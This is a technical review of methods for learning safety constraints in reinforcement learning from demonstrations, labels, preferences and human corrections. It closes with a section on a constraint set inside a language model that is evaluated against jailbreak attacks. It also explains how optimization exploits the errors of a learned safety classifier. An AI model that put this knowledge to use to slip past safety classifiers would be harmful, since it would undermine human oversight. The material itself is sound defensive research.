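These methods need a sensor that measures how close the agent is to violating the constraint. No such sensor exists for constraints that only people can judge. Some sensors detect only violations. A crash detector, for example, gives the same reading 5 m from a wall as 5 cm from it, so SafeOpt could not use it to certify anything new as safe.

An agent that can only detect crashes after they happen can still reduce their number by running more tests. Suppose a machine fails above some unknown setting between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to locate this threshold to within 0.01. It can halve the interval with each test, which takes seven tests and causes a failure in about half of them. Or it can start at 0 and go up by 0.01 at a time, which may take 100 tests but causes only one failure. If the threshold differs between 100 unrelated situations, even the cautious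 method causes about 100 failures.

A yes-or-no signal is much more useful if it sometimes appears before the agent reaches the limit. Sridharan and Yoo's theory allows a signal whose probability rises with the constraint function, such as a wheel-slip alarm that goes off more often on steeper ground. The agent can then estimate the slope from the frequency of alarms while still on safe ground, though it needs many more readings than with a direct measurement.

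The problem is easier if violations are acceptable. Sridharan and Yoo show that the learner can then carry out the ordinary algorithm's proposals, which are safe under at least one of the remaining constraint functions. Its regret is no higher than the ordinary algorithm's, and U bounds the sum of the constraint values over all rounds, although safe rounds can offset violations in this sum. The measure V does not appear in this result because the learner no longer gives up reward for safety. In the example where only a = 0 was known to be safe, the learner could try another force in the first round and start learning c from the outcome.

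## Learning constraints from demonstrations

When no sensor can measure how close an agent is to a limit, the agent can still learn something about the limit from people who already respect it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever chore it is doing. Few owners would think to write this rule down, but they follow it when they do the chores themselves. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing tasks safely. The expert only has to do the tasks, whereas other methods ask people to label or compare behaviour.

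The main evidence for a constraint is reward that the expert gave up. Suppose a courier wants to reach customers quickly, and the road through a park takes 5 minutes while the road around it takes 8. If the courier always drives around the park, something on the park road is probably forbidden. If the park road took 10 minutes, the courier would have a reason to avoid it anyway, so its absence from the recordings would not be evidence of a constraint. Most methods therefore need to know what reward the expert was pursuing.

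### Alternating between the policy and the constraint

The usual formulation has two levels. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f along the trajectories of a policy π. For each of K tasks with rewards r₁, …, r_K, the lower level finds the best policy under the current constraint estimate ĉ:

πₖ = argmax over π of J(π, rₖ), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The upper level then chooses the constraint that penalizes these policies most, compared with the expert's policies eₖ:

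ĉ = argmax over c of (1/K) Σₖ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(eₖ, c) ].

The two levels alternate, and the upper one averages over the learner's policies from all rounds so far. In the first round there is no constraint, so the learner drives through the park. The courier never did, so the upper level gives the park road a high cost. In the next round the learner may find a 6-minute route through a pedestrian street, and the upper level gives that street a high cost too. The process ends when the learner drives like the courier.

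Learning a penalty and adding it to the reward can fail when the task changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which the best route earns 10 but crosses a forbidden spot, and the second-best route earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the spot explains why the expert takes the second route. If that route's reward later falls to 8, the forbidden route earns 8.5 after the penalty and the learner takes it, which a constraint would have prevented.

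Some limits cannot be expressed as a penalty. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider an agent with two actions, each of which it may use at most half the time. The only permitted policy chooses between them with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, so always taking the first action would also be optimal, even though it breaks a limit.

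### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

The courier's recordings are consistent with a ban on the whole park, a ban on one bridge in the park, or a ban on every street the courier never used. Kim and colleagues explain that learning from a single task tends to produce the last of these because standard algorithms make the learner act partly at random. The learner therefore visits every state it can reach, and the upper level then improves its objective by forbidding everything the expert did not do.

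A common remedy is to prefer the smallest forbidden set that explains the expert's behaviour. This gives the agent more freedom, but it is optimistic. If banning the bridge is enough to explain the detour, the learner will treat the rest of the park as allowed, even if some of it is forbidden.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted how many unsafe sets remain possible in a small example. An expert takes the shortest safe paths across a grid of 25 squares, some of which are unsafe. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. A demonstration shows that the squares on its path are safe and that every shorter path to the same goal contains at least one unsafe square, since the expert would otherwise have taken that path.

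| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible unsafe sets, using only the squares visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible unsafe sets, also using the shorter paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration can reduce the last number to one. At least one of two particular squares is unsafe, but no task has a shorter path that crosses only one of them, so either square or both could be unsafe.

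### States that are certainly safe or unsafe

A grid cell is certainly unsafe if every constraint that fits the data marks it as unsafe. To test a cell, Chou and colleagues assume that it is safe and use an integer program to search for an unsafe set that avoids every demonstration but intersects every trajectory that scores better on the expert's objective. If no such set exists, the cell is unsafe. The method requires the expert's objective and the dynamics, because a better-scoring trajectory is informative only if the expert could have followed it.

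Even with unlimited demonstrations, this test can certify only the outer layer of an unsafe region. It can identify a state as unsafe only if every other state on the unsafe trajectory is known to be safe, so the trajectory must have exactly one state inside the region. If the system moves at most 0.5 m per step, that state must be within 0.5 m of the region's edge. Parts of this layer can also stay unknown, for example along a straight wall where every shortcut passes through several unsafe states.

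Demonstrations from an imperfect expert are weaker evidence, because a trajectory with slightly lower cost may also have been safe. For recordings of people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues therefore treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. These recordings produced the largest errors in their experiments. The method worked best when it had little to learn, as when it recovered the exact slope limit for a robot on hilly ground from one demonstration. There it only had to learn which slopes were too steep, not which places were unsafe.

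The grid method can certify as safe only the cells that an expert has visited. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) can also certify unvisited states, because it assumes that the unsafe region has a certain form, such as a union of boxes. Its algorithm classifies any state as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or uncertain. Suppose a road has exactly one unsafe stretch, the 4 km mark is unsafe, and the 6 km mark is safe. Then everything beyond 6 km is certainly safe, because a single stretch that included 4 km and any point beyond 6 km would also include 6 km.

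However, if a second stretch at 8 km is also unsafe, the algorithm will certify it as safe. The 2019 paper notes that data alone cannot provide an upper limit on the number of boxes, since an obstacle may not have affected any demonstration. Allowing more boxes than necessary restores the guarantee, but the algorithm can then classify fewer states with certainty.

### CoCoRL: mixtures of safe demonstrations

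Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, does not need to know the experts' rewards. It works with CMDPs and describes each policy π by a list of features f(π), such as the expected total amount of speeding and of close following in an episode. The true constraints have the form

φⱼ · f(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every j,

where the weights φⱼ and the limits ξⱼ are unknown. The method assumes that every demonstrated policy satisfies them.

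Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ are safe, and a third policy π has features λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂), with λ between 0 and 1. Then, for every constraint j,

φⱼ · f(π) = λ φⱼ · f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φⱼ · f(π₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

So π is safe too, even though φⱼ and ξⱼ are unknown. The same argument covers mixtures of any number of demonstrations. CoCoRL certifies as safe every policy whose features lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, and searches among them for the one with the highest reward.

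Suppose three demonstrations have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their convex hull is a triangle. CoCoRL certifies a policy with features (0.5, 0.5) because that point is the average of the last two. It does not certify a policy with features (1, 1), which is outside the triangle. The demonstrations fit both a rule that limits each feature to 1, which would make this policy safe, and a rule that limits their sum to 1, which would make it unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set anyone can certify without further assumptions.

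The proof depends on the choice of features. Suppose the only feature is a car's average sideways position, and one expert passes a tree 2 m to its left while another passes 2 m to its right. Their positions average to zero, the same as for a car that drives straight into the tree, so CoCoRL would certify driving into the tree as safe. The theorem does not cover this case because the cost of hitting a tree is not a linear function of position. Using the time spent in each state and action as features avoids the problem when there are finitely many states and actions, but the learner can then do little more than replay mixtures of the demonstrations.

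Kim and colleagues criticize CoCoRL for this limitation and warn that it may perform very badly on new tasks. Their criticism applies less when the features are coarser, because different routes can then have the same features. In one of Lindner and colleagues' tests, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection and then had to drive straight across. It did so safely and performed much better than a method that could only choose among the demonstrated policies.

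Recorded demonstrations give only estimates of the features. Suppose an episode's total cost can be at most 10 (with γ = 0.9), there are two features and one constraint, and 100 experts provide demonstrations. Under the published formula, each expert must provide 76 trajectories to keep the excess cost below 1 with 95% confidence. The formula's proof seems to omit a square when applying a standard inequality, and correcting this raises the number to about 380.

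In 100 random grid worlds, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, while methods that learned a penalty did not. It also stayed safe in the driving simulator, where it earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimizer sometimes failed to find any policy inside the hull, and the car waited at the intersection.

### Using several tasks to narrow the answer

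Kim and colleagues keep the two-level method but require one constraint to explain the demonstrations from many tasks. For example, a courier who never enters the park on the way to one customer may cross part of it on the way to another, which rules out a constraint that forbids the whole park.

Kim and colleagues derive a condition under which the constraint is unique apart from its scale. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the condition requires as many different optimal experts as there are state–action pairs. The constraint must reduce the reward each expert earns, and no expert may be a mixture of the others. A grid of 100 squares with four actions would need 400 such experts, so they consider exact recovery too ambitious for realistic problems.

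Their main guarantee is instead about the learner's behaviour. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the true constraint is among the candidates, then with enough tasks the learner will be nearly as safe as the expert and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks. The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the permitted error halves. Because the guarantee is an average over tasks, a learner can meet it and still be unsafe on a rare task.

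In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten goals in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost that was hidden from the learner. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

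On single tasks, the method recovered a speed limit and a position limit when the candidate constraints were restricted to linear functions of the relevant quantity. With noise added to the expert's actions, it no longer found the exact limit, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

### Why the result is a backward reachable tube

Suppose many drivers, whose brakes can slow them by at most 6 m/s², approach a wall and all stop in time. None of their recordings contains a car 5 m from the wall and travelling at 10 m/s, because a crash would already be unavoidable. We cannot tell from the recordings whether that state is forbidden in itself or only leads to a crash.

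Qadri and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F be the failure set and B its backward reachable tube. An expert that maximizes an objective while never entering F has the same optimal policies as one that maximizes the same objective while never entering B.

A policy that never enters F can never enter B either, because from any state in B it would be bound to reach F later. In the other direction, B contains F, so a policy that never enters B never enters F. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and the best of these are the same. (If there are disturbances such as wind, the expert has to be safe against the worst of them for this argument to work.)

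The lemma shows that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish F from B. A further theorem shows that inverse constraint learning picks B under ideal conditions. Here the upper level is a classifier that compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state, and the best classifier assigns the cost

c(s) = ln( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ),

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the visit frequencies of the learner and the expert. In the first round the learner has no constraint and, because it acts partly at random, visits every state. The theorem assumes that the expert also acts randomly enough to visit every state outside B. The cost is then finite outside B and infinite inside it. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and the classifier would forbid those as well, though demonstrations of more tasks reduce this problem.

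Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and a sluggish one by up to 0.7. Both moved forward at 0.6 by default and faced disturbances of up to 0.6, so only the agile car could back away against the largest disturbance. They computed each car's tube numerically, then used Kim and colleagues' algorithm to learn a constraint for each from about 200 demonstrations.

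The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The agile car's forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was clearly larger. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the difference because they mostly used agile systems, whose tubes are almost the same as their failure sets. The experiment covers only one simple system, but the lemma does not depend on it.

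### Transferring a learned constraint to other dynamics

Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that a constraint, unlike a penalty, keeps its meaning when the dynamics change. This is true of the real constraint, but the inferred one depends on the expert's dynamics. The learner infers from the drivers with 6 m/s² brakes that it must keep a distance of at least v²/12 at speed v, which is 8.3 m at 10 m/s. The table shows what happens when cars with different brakes use this rule, either as a description of the safe set or as a constraint that their plans must satisfy at every future step.

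| Learner's brakes | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Rule used as the safe set | Rule used as a constraint on every future step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 8.3 m, and the car hits the wall at 5.8 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8.3 m | 8.3 m | 8.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6.3 m | 8.3 m | 8.3 m |

A car with weaker brakes is safe only if it plans ahead with its own dynamics, while one with stronger brakes is safe either way but keeps 2 m more distance than it needs. Qadri and colleagues show that when the learner plans ahead, the result can be too cautious but not unsafe, provided the inferred region contains the whole failure set. In some cases, no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint.

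This helps to explain why CoCoRL stayed safe in Lindner and colleagues' transfer tests, which changed how reliably actions succeeded in the grid worlds and how aggressively the other cars drove. CoCoRL recalculates each policy's features under the new dynamics, and the convexity proof still applies because the cost of a given set of features is unchanged. The hull can still be smaller than necessary, since it leaves out anything the original experts could not do safely.

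Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. With brakes of 4, 6 and 8 m/s², this would reduce the forbidden distance from the wall at 10 m/s to 6.3 m. That distance would approach zero only if some of the cars could stop almost instantly. But if even one of the learned constraints misses part of an obstacle, the combined constraint misses it too.

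Chou and colleagues' grid method is another way to separate the obstacle from the dynamics. The true failure set always fits their data, so under their assumptions any cell that is unsafe in every set that fits the data belongs to the failure set itself, not just to the tube. This works because the method uses the dynamics explicitly, but it certifies only part of the failure set's outer layer.

### Refining the dynamics model afterwards

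Qadri and colleagues compare different vehicles, not successive models of the same vehicle, so any conclusion about an agent that learns a constraint and then refines its dynamics model is an inference from their result.

A learned constraint can include the demonstrators' caution about the dynamics, so a better model may not let the learner act less conservatively. Suppose the drivers did not know how good their brakes were and always assumed they could brake at only 4 m/s². The learner would infer from their recordings that it must keep 12.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If it later finds that its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², it could safely reduce this distance to 10 m, but the learned constraint would still require 12.5 m.

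The old model may also have distorted the constraint, because the lower level uses that model to work out what the expert could have done. Suppose the model overestimates the car's acceleration and predicts that a trip could take 8 seconds, when the fastest possible time is 10. The expert takes 10 seconds, and the learner infers a speed limit to explain the difference. That limit remains in the stored constraint after the model is corrected, even though the demonstration no longer gives a reason for it.

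The agent should therefore keep the demonstrations and infer the constraint again whenever its model changes substantially. Zanon and Gros's controller would have to keep every past transition for a similar reason if it changed its linear model. The new constraint can be stricter than the old one. If the old model underestimated the car's acceleration, the corrected model may show that the expert could have driven faster but chose not to, and the agent may already be exceeding the new limit. As with predictive controllers, the agent needs to check that it has a safe plan from its current state before it adopts the update.

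### Safety while the constraint estimate is changing

Most of these methods learn from a fixed set of recordings and train their policies in simulation. Liu and colleagues classify 12 of the 18 methods they list as assuming full coverage by the demonstrations. SafeQIL, a more recent method from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), is designed to help the agent in states that the expert never visited.

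SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s resembles the demonstrated ones, but does not produce an explicit constraint. The agent mainly pursues its reward where φ is high and mainly receives a penalty of ln φ(s) where φ is low. This penalty is −0.7 for φ = 0.5 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a demonstrated one, which gives it a reason to return to familiar states. The agent starts acting in its environment before the classifier has learned anything.

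Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. They compared it with two earlier methods, ICRL and VICRL, and with an ordinary algorithm that ignored safety. The table shows the average safety cost per episode after training, with the better of two settings for ICRL.

| Task | Human | No safety | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
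| Reaching a goal among hazards | 0 | 49 | 43 | 63 | 34 |
| Circling within boundaries | 0 | 392 | 34 | 5 | 29 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | 0 | 299 | 146 | 35 | 70 |
| Pushing a box with a car | 0 | 245 | 179 | 56 | 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but no learned policy came close to matching the human demonstrators' zero cost on all four. On the goal task, VICRL had a higher cost than the algorithm that ignored safety. SafeQIL also earned less reward than the demonstrators on every task except circling. These figures are for fully trained agents, so they exclude any violations during training.

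None of these methods guarantees safety while an agent in the real world is still learning both its policy and the constraint. The two-level methods even rely on unsafe behaviour, because the upper level learns what to forbid from cases where the learner does things that the expert avoided. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the car would drive through the park in the first round.

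CoCoRL and the 2019 method of Chou and colleagues come closest to updating constraint sets safely, because their certified sets are pessimistic. If their assumptions hold, a new safe demonstration can rule out possible constraints but cannot reintroduce any, so everything already certified stays certified. The agent still needs a simulator or an accurate model to find a good policy inside the certified set, since CoCoRL's own optimizer tries policies at random.

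The agent also cannot enlarge CoCoRL's certified set by itself. SafeOpt can expand its safe set because each measurement shows the remaining safety margin. A CoCoRL agent that stays inside the hull only produces policies already certified as safe, so someone has to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the hull to enlarge it.

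## Learning constraints from labels and preferences

Most passengers can tell when a lane change was too aggressive, but no sensor measures aggressiveness, and a passenger who can't drive can't demonstrate a better lane change. People can still judge the agent's behaviour by labelling it as safe or unsafe, choosing the better of two runs, or correcting the agent while it is running.

Whether an agent can safely update its constraint set from such judgements depends on whether it is safe while collecting them, whether the learned set lies inside the true one, and how many judgements it needs.

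### Labels for single actions

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents a method called SABRE. Between episodes, the agent may ask a person whether an action would be safe in a state it has visited. SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules and keeps those that agree with every answer so far. The agent takes an action only if all the remaining rules permit it, just as μlearning requires an action to be acceptable under every remaining dynamics model.

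Suppose a cleaning robot knows it is safe 1 m from the top of a staircase. It can ask its owner whether moving 0.4 m forward would be safe. If the owner says yes, the robot may make that move in the next episode and then ask about a further step. Unlike a crash detector, the owner can judge a move the robot has never made.

Yes-or-no labels are harder to extrapolate from than measurements. If the owner has labelled 1 m safe and 0.2 m unsafe, the robot cannot tell which distances in between are safe. A measured safety margin would have given it much more information. SABRE therefore rewards the agent for visiting states that the remaining candidate rules classify differently, since labels for those states are the most useful.

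If the class contains the true rule and the agent knows one safe policy, such as standing still, it never takes an unsafe action, even during training. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. In a small simulation of 7,000 episodes, the agent took no unsafe action and ended with a near-optimal policy. Bennett and colleagues consider the need for the class to contain the true rule a major limitation. The answers must also be correct, because a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true rule.

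### Assigning blame within a longer run

Labelling single actions is a lot of work. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, let an evaluator label a whole segment of a run, which counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Their algorithm, RLSF, then has to work out which steps were to blame. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step is safe, the whole segment is safe with probability

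Πₜ p(sₜ, aₜ).

For long segments this product is too close to zero for stable training. With p = 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, it is about 0.00004. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best possible estimate is then

p(s, a) = g/(g + b),

where g and b are the frequencies of the step in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF treats a step as unsafe if this value is below ½.

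A truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its g is zero and RLSF always classifies it as unsafe. RLSF can also classify harmless steps as unsafe. If a car uses a certain street in 100 runs, and 70 of them include a near miss elsewhere, the street gets p = 0.3 and is classified as unsafe. RLSF's only errors are therefore safe steps classified as unsafe, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. However, the proof requires correct labels and feedback on every state. In practice, a neural network has to classify states that the evaluator hasn't seen, and it can misclassify them in either direction.

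The formula also implies that learning from labels for whole runs, like learning from demonstrations, can confuse the failure set with its backward reachable tube. Every run that enters the tube ends in a failure, so g is zero there too. Labeling shorter segments reduces this effect.

RLSF learns from labels on the agent's own runs, including unsafe ones, so it needs a simulator. In the driving tasks, untrained agents broke the constraints so often that nearly every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps instead. To reduce the evaluator's work, RLSF shows the evaluator only those runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. This worked better than choosing a similar number of runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. A script that knew the true cost provided all the labels, so the tests don't show how human labelling mistakes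 would affect RLSF.

### Learning the numbers in a known rule

Sometimes people know the form of a rule but not the numbers in it. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A speed limit, for example, is

G(¬(u > u_max)),

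where G means "always", ¬ means "not", u is the speed, and u_max is unknown. The method alternates between two levels. The upper level uses Bayesian optimization to find the numbers that minimize

½ × (share of safe runs that the rule rejects + share of unsafe runs that it accepts).

The lower level trains a policy to maximize reward under this rule, with a cost of 1 for each step that breaks it. A person then labels 50 runs of the new policy as safe or unsafe, and both levels repeat with the larger data set. Learning ends when at least 90% of the new runs are safe, or 75% on the hardest task.

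The new labels are useful because they come from the latest policy, which is likely to exploit any mistakes in the current rule. But the agent reveals those mistakes by breaking the true rule, so it isn't safe while it learns. Yifru and Baheri also acknowledge that the final policy may be unsafe. Their earlier paper, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives convergence theorems and error bounds for a related method, which they tested in grid worlds.

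In the 2024 experiments, a script again provided the labels. For a simulated running robot, the method learned a speed limit of 3.35 when the true limit was 3.21, so the learned constraint set was too large. Checking the learned rule against the labels did not reveal the error, because the rule classified every labelled run correctly. This means no labelled run can have had a top speed between the two limits.

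A harder task had eight circular hazards at unknown positions. The learned rule placed one hazard about 0.6 units from its true position, which is more than the hazard's radius of 0.4. The rule misclassified only 5.3% of runs, but the policy trained under it had an average cost of 24.3 per episode, about five times the 4.9 under the true rule. Without any rule, the average cost was 48.8.

### How a 99% accurate classifier can fail

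Classification accuracy is an average over past runs, but policy optimization searches for the highest-reward behaviour that the classifier accepts. If breaking the rule increases reward, that behaviour is often a violation the classifier fails to detect.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes, of which 100 are forbidden shortcuts, each faster than any permitted route. The classifier classifies each route correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others, so it is about 99% accurate on past trips spread evenly over all the routes. The robot now takes the fastest route that the classifier accepts. This route is permitted only if the classifier rejects all 100 shortcuts, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Otherwise, the robot takes a forbidden route on every trip.

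If there were only five shortcuts, the classifier would have a 95% chance of rejecting them all. But a robot with continuous actions usually has far more than 100 ways to break a rule, although the classifier tends to make the same error on similar ones.

After the robot takes a forbidden route, a person can label the route and retrain the classifier. The robot then takes the next shortcut that the classifier accepts, if there is one. Repeating this process eventually removes the errors that matter, but the robot finds each one by breaking the rule.

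Optimization can exploit a classifier only where it accepts something unsafe. Wrongly rejecting a permitted route wastes time but causes no violation. A pessimistic rule like SABRE's may therefore have much lower overall accuracy and still be safe.

### Comparing two runs

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn a cost function.

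 Their method, PbCRL, starts from the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here Ĉ(τ) is the learned total cost of a run. If the two costs are 1 and 3, the person has an 88% probability of preferring the lower-cost run. Training adjusts the cost function to minimize the average of −ln P over people's choices.

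Comparisons alone can't locate the safety limit, because adding the same constant to every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged. PbCRL also uses labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose cost is set at zero, so a run τ with estimated cost Ĉ(τ) is safe with probability σ(−Ĉ(τ)).

A model can rank and label every run correctly and still be wrong about whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a true cost of 1 below the limit, and the tenth is 20 above it because one collision led to several more. The average is 1.1 above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. A model that puts the tenth run only 2 above the limit still ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is 0.7 below the limit, so the policy appears safe. According to Li and colleagues, the standard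 model tends to produce this error because it learns roughly symmetric costs, while real costs often include a few very large values.

Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width δ. For an unsafe run, the usual loss −ln σ(Ĉ(τ)) becomes

−ln σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ),

which pushes the learned cost further above zero. They prove that, from the same starting point, this always gives unsafe runs a higher learned cost than the standard loss. The proof establishes the direction of the correction but not the right size. In their tests δ = 1 worked best, while δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts δ to match the predicted share of unsafe runs to the share in the labels. This check would miss the error in the example above, where both sets of costs make one run in ten unsafe.

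PbCRL first trains on stored judgements, then collects small batches of new ones while the policy learns. Another loss term encourages the learned costs to vary, which gives the policy a clearer signal. The table shows the average true cost of the final policies on three simulated navigation tasks, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | True cost function known | PbCRL | RLSF | Standard preference model |
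|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 8.2 (5.8) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 20.1 (1.1) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 50.8 (9.0) |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, as expected from the argument about large costs. RLSF was so cautious that it earned little reward, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to treat harmless steps as unsafe. PbCRL's average cost was close to the limit but did not exceed it.

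These figures describe trained policies, and nothing in the method keeps the agent safe during training. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under the learned constraint, but this doesn't show that the learned set lies inside the true one. They also assume that people make no mistakes.

### Corrections during operation

A person watching a robot can also intervene before something goes wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use such corrections to update the constraint in a predictive controller. The constraint on a planned trajectory ξ has the form

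g_θ(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0,

with known features φ and unknown weights θ. The person pushes the robot or presses a key to signal a direction, such as "up" or "left". The algorithm ignores the strength of the correction, so the person doesn't have to judge how far the robot should move.

Xie and colleagues assume that a correction, on average, points toward a lower value of

J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ)),

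where J is the cost of the task, γ is a positive constant, and the second term rises steeply near the safety limit. They also assume that the plan is still safe when the person intervenes. Each assumption gives a linear inequality for θ, so every correction cuts away part of the set of possible weights. The controller continues with the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. With this choice, each correction removes at least 1/r of the set's volume.

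Let V₀ be the volume of the initial set, and suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of volume V_ρ. The algorithm then finds acceptable weights after at most

K = ln(V₀/V_ρ) / ln(r/(r − 1))

corrections, rounded up. In a pendulum simulation with two unknown weights, an initial area of 64 and a ball of radius 0.02, the formula gives 16. The algorithm needed about 12 simulated corrections on average. A second theorem covers an initial set that contains no acceptable weights. The estimates then move toward the edge of the set, which the algorithm can detect. In one test it did so after seven corrections.

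Neither theorem guarantees safety during learning. The controller uses the centre of the set of weights that are still possible, so its plan may be unsafe under other weights in that set. Safety depends on a person correcting the robot in time or pressing an emergency stop.

Fifteen people tested the method. In two simulation games, about 89% of trials succeeded. With a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, 84% succeeded. The researchers sealed the watering pot during learning, so early mistakes couldn't spill anything. Failures came mainly from corrections in the wrong direction, which can permanently rule out the true weights.

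The learned constraint was also accurate only where people had intervened. In one game, a drone had to fly through a gate to reach targets that were all above it. Most corrections came near the gate's top edge, so the learned boundary matched that edge but missed the bottom one. Xie and colleagues warn that the drone would fail if someone placed a target below the gate.

| Method | Safe while collecting judgements? | Learned set inside the true one? | Judgements in the experiments |
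|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Yes, if the class contains the true rule | Yes, under the same condition | Labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs encountered |
| RLSF | No | Yes, if correct labels cover every state | About 1,950 queries in one comparison |
| Yifru and Baheri | No | Not necessarily | About 320 to 870 labelled runs, depending on the task |
| PbCRL | No | No proof, but average costs were within the limits | Stored judgements plus small batches during training |
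| Xie and colleagues | Only if the person intervenes in time | Not where nobody has made corrections | About 7 to 17 corrections per successful trial |

### A constraint set inside a language model

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply constraint learning to text. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), computes features f from one layer and learns a constraint set of the form

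φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

CoCoRL's constraints have the same linear form, but computing its convex hull is impractical with thousands of dimensions. SaP instead trains a classifier on safe and unsafe examples, and loses CoCoRL's guarantee. When the numbers fall outside the learned set, SaP replaces them with nearby ones inside it before the model chooses its next word or word fragment. SaP doesn't change the model's weights, which is why *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) calls it a "post-hoc method".

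Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack meant to make a model produce harmful text. The labelled examples came from stored attacks, mainly the three kinds most effective against each model.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | Successful attacks with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The researchers also steered the models with an ordinary neural-network classifier. On Llama2-7B, it classified 97.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for SaP, but it was a weaker defence. This is probably because steering searches for a nearby point that the classifier accepts, and that point may be one that it wrongly accepts, as in the delivery robot example.

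SaP has no formal safety guarantee. Under many attacks it also made the output incoherent, especially with Ministral-8B, so some of the blocked attacks may have produced useless text rather than a sensible refusal.
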